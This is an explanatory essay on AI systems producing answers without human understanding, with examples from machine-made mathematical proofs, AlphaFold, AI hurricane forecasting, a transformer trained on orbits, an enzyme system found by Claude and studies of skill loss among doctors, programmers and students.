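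The worry about oracles also applies to questions nobody asks for practical reasons. Suppose a problem would take a hundred mathematicians twenty years, and they would develop three new methods along the way. If a machine produces the answer in the second year, the methods can still be discovered, but fewer people have a reason to look for them. Funders and doctoral students are likely to prefer a problem that is still open. The loss is smaller if the machine's proof contains equally good methods, but somebody has to find them in it.

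A result from November illustrates the risk. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products made by multiplying together one entry from each row and column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can work out large determinants quickly, but the best known method for permanents takes about 2ⁿ steps for a table with n rows. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method for permanents can be built from additions and multiplications alone.

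Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and others had spent about 25 years developing to settle a closely related question. If a machine had proved the conjecture in 2000, people might never have developed that theory. Its defenders can say that it has connected computing with other parts of mathematics, while critics can say that it was a very long detour. Who is right depends on whether the theory turns out to be useful for anything else.

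On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published the statement "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Wilton made a related point in October, describing open problems as a resource built up by mathematicians over decades or centuries that gives them long-term goals.

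### Answers and solutions

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) deny that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which must also contain ideas that mathematicians can grasp, connect with what they know and use elsewhere. In the past the two usually went together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. An AI system can produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible, which they consider an answer but not a solution.

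De Toffoli and Duede apply the same standard to arguments that lack rigour, which they don't count as solutions either. Jaffe and Quinn had complained that an incomplete proof of an important theorem, like Thurston's, can discourage others from working on it, because the credit has already been taken but there is no complete proof to build on. De Toffoli and Duede's essay on the Riemann proof explains that they also value a person's ability, in principle, to check a proof without trusting anyone.

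If a solution has to be intelligible, as their definition requires, it is unclear whether Appel and Haken solved the four-colour problem. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, is an even harder case. Mathematicians use it, although its proof covers tens of thousands of pages by many mathematicians and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the proof as something no human had fully understood. Intelligibility also depends on who is reading and when. The Riemann proof could become a solution in five years, without any change to the Lean code, if people learned to follow it.

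An answer that nobody understands can be valuable too. As Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these now hold without the "if". One example, which needs the generalized hypothesis, is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. It checks whether n is prime by running a short calculation with each whole number up to 2(ln n)², which means about 106,000 calculations for a number of about 100 digits. The test was always fast, but until November it could prove a number prime only if one assumed the hypothesis. The practical gain is small, because other fast methods already existed.

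In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) disagrees with critics of OpenAI's October release about whether it was welcome, but largely agrees with them about what should happen next. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the release and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson asks readers to imagine G. H. Hardy making that complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of strange new formulas. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but is sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do many new things, some of them practical. He sees this as another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work.

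Most of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release are general proofs. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples, or 21 per cent. This weighs against another objection, that AI might be good mainly at answers that teach people little, such as a single counterexample that disproves a general claim and that a computer can sometimes find by searching.

This count doesn't show that the proofs are instructive, since even a proof of a general claim can consist of a thousand separate cases. It also doesn't address Tao's point. According to Leech and colleagues, the release included proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. If machines use up important problems that quickly, mathematicians need new ones sooner and have less time to learn from each.

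### How quickly people have caught up

In some cases understanding has followed quickly. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the August result about the zeros of the zeta function, the number theorist Youness Lamzouri gave a talk about it in Bonn for a general mathematical audience. The day after the two proofs of Valiant's conjecture appeared, Aaronson could describe the outline they seemed to share, though he said he understood little so far. Both proofs compress a supposed fast method and finish with a diagonal argument, the same kind of trick Turing used for his machine that prints the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit.

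Roman Sauer needed only a night to recognise his favourite trick in the October papers. It replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He had used it with Sabine Braun in a paper about curvature. OpenAI's model had applied it to two other problems, which Sauer thought could hardly have been further apart, and he called the solutions deeply creative. Recognising one's own idea is easier than learning someone else's, so his case fits Grimm's view that explanations work best for prepared listeners. But he also learned how widely the idea could be applied.

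Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had an AI model look for a faster way to solve the old problem of finding the cheapest network of cables that connects a set of towns, given the cost of each possible cable. The new method takes time proportional to the number of possible cables and makes no random choices, a combination computer scientists had wanted for decades. According to Aaronson, the three credit the AI with the main ideas. Before publishing the proof, they checked it carefully and then simplified it, so readers received an explanation along with the answer.

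Most of these examples are fairly small steps from what specialists already knew. Thurston observed that people in the same field can often explain the idea of a new proof to each other in minutes, while most of the audience at a typical general lecture gets little from it. The Riemann proof seems to draw on so many fields that few people are specialists in all of them. Even there, AI has helped a good deal. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write his guide, and Sernau's group used Claude to shorten the code.

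Proof checking is speeding up much faster than reading. Quanta Magazine reports that a large team of AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in September, and that by November the same job took 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math has since translated the classification of finite simple groups, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Mathematicians can now build on earlier results with more confidence, but there is no sign that they read ten times faster than before. Unless AI systems become much better at explaining, or people become choosier about what they read, the number of verified results that nobody understands will grow.

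The best sign that people have understood machine proofs would be that they use the ideas in new work, but so far there is little evidence of this. The clearest case is the Riemann proof. Alpöge wrote that he recognised an argument in OpenAI's October release as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. His timeline for the Riemann proof begins on the day of that release, and adding the repeated zeros was one of the main steps. Although he worked with Claude throughout, he did take an idea from one machine's proof and help turn it into something much stronger within about six weeks. He had been preparing since his student days, when he planned to attack the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool it might need.

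## Answers without theory in the natural sciences

Doctors relied on answers they couldn't explain long before mathematicians had to. General anaesthesia and lithium show what people can do with such answers, and where not having an explanation causes problems.

### Medicines without mechanisms

In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a growth from the patient's neck. Within about a year, surgeons in many countries were using ether or chloroform. They didn't need a theory of how the drugs worked, because they could see whether a patient was unconscious and adjust the dose.

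Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. For example, halothane dissolves in oil about 160 times as well as nitrous oxide (laughing gas). Half of patients lie still during a cut when halothane makes up about 0.75 per cent of the gas in their lungs, so the figure for nitrous oxide should be about 160 × 0.75 = 120 per cent. The measured figure is about 104 per cent. Both figures are above 100 per cent, so a patient at ordinary pressure can't breathe in enough nitrous oxide for surgery without a second drug.

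Anaesthetics that dissolve better in oil are generally more potent, which suggested that they work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. But researchers later found substances that dissolve well in oil and don't cause anaesthesia. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also act on a firefly protein even when no fat is present. Most researchers now think the drugs act mainly on proteins in nerve cells, though how this makes a person unconscious is still unclear.

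Doctors had trouble preventing deaths from chloroform because they didn't know how it killed. In 1848 fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener died within minutes of inhaling it for the removal of a toenail. For the next sixty years doctors disagreed about whether chloroform killed people by stopping their breathing or their heart. A commission in Hyderabad experimented on hundreds of animals and concluded in 1889 that it killed by stopping breathing. But in 1911 Goodman Levy showed in cats that a light dose could throw the heart into a fatal rhythm, especially when the blood contained a lot of adrenaline. Doctors who had given frightened patients only a little chloroform to be safe had probably made it more dangerous.

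The Australian psychiatrist John Cade discovered lithium's effect on mania while testing a mistaken theory. He suspected that people with mania had a poison in their urine, and he used a lithium salt to dissolve one of the urine's ingredients so that he could inject it into guinea pigs. The animals became placid, probably because the lithium had made them ill. In 1949 Cade reported that lithium had calmed ten patients with mania. The first patient recovered well enough to leave hospital, but died of lithium poisoning in 1950.

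A helpful dose of lithium is not far below a poisonous one, so doctors learned to measure the level in patients' blood. This made the treatment much safer but didn't explain how it works. Doctors still can't reliably predict which patients will respond, and nobody has been able to design a drug that does the same thing with less harm. Researchers know several enzymes that lithium blocks, but not which of them matters for mania.

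Neither drug's success ended the search for its mechanism. Deaths, side effects and patients who did not respond gave researchers reasons to continue.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape, which largely determines what the protein does, used to take months or years of experiments and often cost $100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) describes how quickly this changed. In a contest held every two years to predict protein shapes, the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 out of 100 until 2016. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90, roughly the accuracy of an experiment. By July 2022, the company had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

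AlphaFold relies heavily on evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, because the two still have to fit together. Comparing related proteins from many species therefore gives clues about which parts of the chain end up close together.

These clues concern only the finished shape. How the chain reaches it is a separate puzzle. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying 10¹³ of them a second would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Many real proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be trying shapes at random, but AlphaFold's prediction doesn't show how they do fold.

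Hill and Stein find that biologists solved new structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold as before, so its predictions had not made experiments pointless. The predictions also made some experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, detectors record how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays but not how the scattered waves line up, and researchers need both to work out the shape. They can often fill the gap by starting from a similar structure, and a prediction can serve as one. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of Hill and Stein's work, reports that for proteins with no solved relative, the use of such starting points rose by 21 percentage points.

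Hill and Stein also looked at research on what proteins do. Only 8 per cent of the roughly 570,000 proteins they studied had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions added far more information about the other 92 per cent. The number of papers on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on those with one, and by more than 35 per cent by 2024. This relative increase could partly reflect researchers moving from one group to the other. Early-stage drug research did not shift in the same way, though the data are noisy and companies keep much of this work private.

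One of Hill and Stein's examples comes from the biochemist Andrea Pauli. Her laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction nobody had known. This prediction helped Pauli's team explain the recognition. They guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that Bouncer recognises, and then confirmed this with experiments.

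*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) gives a less encouraging picture of where the experiments are going. It compares proteins by how much of the chain AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins where that is the whole chain, the number of new experimental structures rose by 41 per cent, and the number of further structures for proteins that already had one rose by 64 per cent. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise, more of them were close relatives of known structures, and entirely new folds became rarer.

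This can fit with Hill and Stein's flat total if biologists did more work on well-covered proteins and less on others. The kinds of structure that became more common show proteins in new positions or attached to other molecules, which a single predicted shape does not provide. So once biologists had the answer to one question, they seem to have moved their effort to related ones. Mohnen and Gans worry that future AI systems trained on these experiments will have data on too few unfamiliar proteins.

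Other studies disagree about whether AlphaFold made protein research more adventurous. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) analysed about 5 million papers, patents and protein structures, with support from Google DeepMind. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the analysis found that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40 per cent more novel structures, and that these are more likely to be unlike known ones. Researchers who took up AlphaFold may have been more adventurous to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. Hill and Stein mention a 2026 study by Qian in which biologists moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. It is therefore fairly clear that research on proteins did not shrink, but unclear whether it became more or less adventurous.

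None of these figures measures research into how protein chains fold. Many people studied folding because they hoped to predict proteins' shapes, and that reason has largely disappeared. Medical researchers still have another reason to study it, since misfolded proteins play a part in Alzheimer's and several other diseases.

### Hurricanes

Conventional weather programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of motion and heat to calculate how the air in each box will change. A learned model skips these calculations. It is trained on decades of weather records to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, and it repeats this step to forecast days ahead.

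The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are, on average, about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts did, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

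Deutsch made a partial exception for weather forecasts because a family deciding whether to leave the coast needs little more than the prediction. The forecast doesn't explain why a storm will turn north, but meteorologists can often work that out because they already knew that the surrounding winds steer hurricanes.

The learned models also rely a good deal on this theory, because they train on records produced by conventional programs. Those programs use the laws of physics to fill large gaps in the instrument measurements, especially over the oceans.

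A lack of theory is most likely to matter for a storm stronger than any in the records. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained a weather model on records with all the strong hurricanes removed, and it failed to forecast the strongest ones. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there. It had apparently learned something about strong storms in general, but only when its training records included some.

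Nobody seems to have measured whether research into how hurricanes work has slowed, but at least some meteorologists now use learned models for that research. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added heat or a small disturbance to the atmosphere in one such model and found that it responded much as theory predicts. The experiments took far less computing than they would have with a conventional program.

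### Orbits

Newton's law of gravity is short enough to test whether a machine that predicts well has also learned the theory. It says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had not seen, its score was above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

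To find out what the model had learned, they looked at how it generalised from a few examples. A physicist who sees the forces on a planet at a few points can work out the rest, because she knows the law. Vafa and colleagues gave the model 1 per cent of the correct forces in our own solar system and trained it to predict the others. It did badly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had another program search for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One of them was

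F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

and three of the five left out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to the correct law every time.

The test is somewhat unfair to the transformer because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. The transformer therefore had little chance of inferring that mass, which the comparison model was given. But it had the positions, so it should at least have inferred that the force falls with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it was using separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

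Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

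They also varied how many past positions the model could use. Over a short time step, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration depends only on where the planet is now, so two positions are enough. When Liu and colleagues limited the model to two, they could read the force from its internal calculations almost exactly, with a score of 0.999. With 100 positions, the score for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with a score of 0.998. That model had learned something like Kepler's description of the orbits rather than Newton's explanation.

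The version with the longer memory predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have chosen the Keplerian version over the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they found the force because they knew to look for it. Extracting a law that nobody knew would be much harder.

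In this case the explanation came more than three centuries before the machine, so the machine could not have stopped anyone from looking for it. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) point out in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* that papers about rediscovering Newton's laws have made little difference to astronomers, whose progress depends mostly on new observations. The experiments are more useful as a warning that an accurate predictor may contain no general theory for people to find.

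### An enzyme system with no known function

In biology, a machine has found something that needs explaining. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an enzyme system associated with repeated stretches of DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database. They found 3,500 candidate systems containing reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that one agent spotted the repeats "by eye".

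Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

In early October the system's function was still unknown. The function of CRISPR itself took 20 years to confirm. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, and in 2007 a company that made bacterial cultures for yogurt and cheese showed by experiment that it protects bacteria against viruses. The company wanted cultures that viruses would not destroy.

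Research into the explanation has barely begun, and Anthropic has set up its own laboratory to do some of it. The agents took only hours to do a kind of search that used to depend on someone happening to notice an odd pattern. If such searches become routine, biologists could have far more unexplained systems than they can test, and would need a way to decide which ones matter.

### Learning chess ideas from AlphaZero

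The chess study described earlier, in which grandmasters learned ideas found inside AlphaZero, is some of the best evidence that people can gain understanding from a machine. Schut and colleagues tested each player before and after the lesson, using new positions in the second test.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

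The first three players had 12 positions in each test and the fourth had 16. Together they answered 13 of 52 correctly in the first test and 24 of 52 in the second. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the second set of positions may have been easier. But players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

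The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero reached the same square in two moves, first placing the bishop where it tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn. After seeing this, the grandmaster could explain that the detour helped because the pawn's advance weakened one of Black's plans and gave White a target. He had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four positions based on this idea, but he found two in the next four.

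Schut and colleagues could check moves against a program that plays better than any human, an advantage that scientists often lack. A biologist studying an unfamiliar enzyme has to run experiments to find out whether an idea is right.

### Which questions people ask

Even if people keep looking for explanations, AI may change which ones they look for. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 that had used AI. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations as those who don't, so scientists have good reason to adopt it.

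To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then compared how widely random batches of papers spread out. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that fewer were building on each other's work. The availability of data seemed to be the main reason for the concentration. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for example, are poorly suited to these methods because they often have little data.

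AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything like 4.63 per cent. Any group of papers that share a method probably covers less ground than the rest, and this might also be true of papers that use electron microscopes. The work that followed from a single AI paper spread slightly more widely than the work that followed from other papers. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that they miss any AI use a paper doesn't mention. Most of their evidence comes from older AI methods, which need a lot of data on one subject. An AI agent that can read any paper and write its own programs may have different effects.

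AlphaFold suggests the effect depends on the tool. It was trained on proteins that people had already studied, but it gave biologists predicted shapes for almost every known protein. Hill and Stein found that research moved towards proteins that had been neglected.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett worry that scientists might not notice if their questions narrowed. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those AI can help test. When a machine gives good answers about a subject, scientists may also overestimate how well they understand it themselves.

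Messeri and Crockett's paper is an argument, not an experiment, but psychologists have found similar illusions in people who weren't using AI. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices work. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena. People rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher if they heard that scientists could explain it, even though they didn't hear the explanation. The effect disappeared when they heard that the explanation was secret. An oracle that anyone can consult might therefore make people feel they understand things they never asked it to explain.

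## What is lost when people stop doing the detailed work

People who feel they understand a subject may not notice that they are losing the ability to work in it. Examining patients, fixing programs and tracing interference all produce answers that an oracle could supply directly. But the work also trains the people who do it, and it sometimes reveals things nobody was looking for.

### Skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for small growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. AI systems can now draw a box around suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who gets used to the box may search less carefully when the system is off.

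*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2025 study in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent).

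The study can't show that AI caused the drop. It didn't randomly assign patients to AI, so the unassisted patients after the change may have differed from those before it. The season was also different.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the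 less experienced doctors' final share was about the same as their first.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect wears off. Their trial was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as big a drop as the Polish one. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, though the study included only six doctors.

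The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 per cent of the marks, though the paper gives 17. That group was not significantly faster on average, although all 26 of its members finished the second task and four of the 26 in the other group ran out of time.

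The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, against one for those with it, and had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. Within the AI group, scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
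| They asked a few questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| They had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| They asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Some people used the assistant for instructions and others used it for explanations, and those who asked for explanations learned more. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may simply have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, so it can't show what happens to someone who uses AI at work for years. Such experiments may also become hard to run. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without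 AI used it anyway.

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a study of nearly a thousand school students in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers, or with only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. In an exam without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well. The exam came straight after the practice, so the study did not measure what students remembered months later.

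These tests took the machine away, so the loss of skill they found matters less where people will still have the machine. For detecting polyps, the loss matters little as long as the system works and every clinic has one. It matters more in programming, because finding faults was the skill that suffered most, and people need it to check what an AI system has written. They could safely skip the checking only if the system were perfect and they knew it was.

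### Tacit knowledge

Some skills are hard to recover because nobody can write them down completely. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, along a curve of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle of the lean. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres, and at twice the speed it is four times as large. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

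The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if people stopped designing and testing them and the last designers retired. American weapons designers told them in interviews that the work relied on judgement that took years to acquire and that neither textbooks nor computer programs contained. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that later countries did not build the bomb any faster than the first. Britain took about five years, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

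The British example is not conclusive, because much of those five years went into building plants to make plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted that people could reinvent the bomb, helped by knowing that it was possible. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 but still maintains its arsenal, so any loss is slow.

A more direct example is Fogbank, a secret material in some American warheads. The government stopped making it around 1990 and needed more about ten years later. By then the plant was gone, few records existed, and most of the people who had made Fogbank had left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the product was not right. They eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed from one of the raw materials. The original workers could not have written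 this down because they hadn't known the impurity mattered.

Fogbank also supports a reply to the worry, because the engineers who recovered the process had to find out why it worked and came to understand it better than the people who had first made the material. People also make some of their tacit knowledge explicit when they have to instruct a machine. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found some who were writing down standards they had carried in their heads, so that AI agents could follow them. But they could do this only because they already had the knowledge, which a beginner who starts by directing agents may not have.

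### Discoveries nobody planned

Fogbank's impurity was found because something went wrong. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, made a much bigger discovery while looking for sources of static that could disturb transatlantic radio telephone calls. He built an antenna about 30 metres long that rotated once every 20 minutes. It picked up nearby thunderstorms, distant thunderstorms and a faint, steady hiss that he couldn't explain.

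At first the hiss seemed to come from the Sun. But over the following months its direction moved away from the Sun, and it reached its peak about four minutes earlier each day. The stars do the same. In a year the Earth turns once more relative to the stars than relative to the Sun, so a star returns to the same place in the sky earlier each day by

24 × 60 / 365 ≈ 3.9 minutes

The source therefore had to be outside the solar system. In 1933 Jansky reported that it lay towards the centre of the Milky Way, and radio astronomy grew out of this discovery.

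An instructing oracle, asked how to get clearer calls, would have described a better antenna, and its answer would not have needed to mention the galaxy. It is less clear what would happen if a machine did Jansky's job. A program built to remove noise would subtract the hiss without investigating it. One told to list every source of static would include the hiss and might explain it. Jansky needed help from a colleague who knew some astronomy, but any current language model could connect a daily shift of four minutes with the stars.

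Automatic processing has delayed a discovery before. In the early 1980s, NASA's software flagged very low ozone readings over Antarctica as probable errors. The software kept the readings, but the flags gave people a reason to doubt them. A British team using ground instruments was the first to publish the discovery of the ozone hole, in 1985.

People also miss what they aren't looking for. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules and hid a picture of a gorilla in one of the scans. Twenty did not report it, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule. A machine can examine every reading without getting tired, and the AI agent that spotted unusual DNA repeats "by eye" did something like what Jansky did. But it was already searching for new biological systems. A fairer test would hide an anomaly in the data for an unrelated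 task and see whether the AI system mentions it.

Even after an anomaly is reported, somebody has to care enough to pursue it. Bell moved Jansky on to other work, and most astronomers ignored his result for years. If a machine reported a thousand anomalies a day, people could easily ignore those too.

### New questions

Detailed work can also show people what to ask next, even when nothing has gone wrong. In the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a Cambridge computer to study cubic equations in two variables. They wanted to know how many solutions an equation has in fractions, which is hard to find out. For each prime p, the computer counted something easier, the number of solutions Nₚ if only remainders after division by p matter. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer multiplied together the ratios Nₚ/p for all primes up to x, and the result seemed to grow like

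C (log x)ʳ

where C is a constant and r, called the rank, is the number of independent solutions in fractions that generate infinitely many others. They turned this pattern into a conjecture that number theorists have worked on ever since. Michael Harris, a number theorist writing in Boston Review, calls it computing's most consequential contribution to mathematics.

People found the question after the machine did the arithmetic, much as Deutsch would expect with a predicting oracle. Something similar happened in 2022. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had trained programs to predict the rank from the counts Nₚ. The programs gave no reasons, but their predictions were so good that the researchers wanted to know why. Alexey Pozdnyakov, an undergraduate, averaged the counts over thousands of equations and found that the averages rise and fall in waves, which nobody had noticed before.

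AI systems now propose questions too. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked experts in language processing to rate research ideas without knowing whether a human researcher or a language model had produced them. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel. The next year, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. The ratings of the AI's ideas then fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared. One explanation is that people who have done this kind of research have a better sense of which ideas will still look good once the details are worked out.

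That experiment used a model from 2024, and such judgements have become outdated. Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) reported in February that the Fields medallist Martin Hairer had seen no genuinely new idea from a language model. In mid-2026, according to *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (2026), mathematicians were still saying that AI could carry out work but not decide its direction. By November, Claude had suggested the chain of lifts in the Riemann proof. That idea was for answering an old question, but it is hard to see why a system that can find such ideas could not also find good questions.

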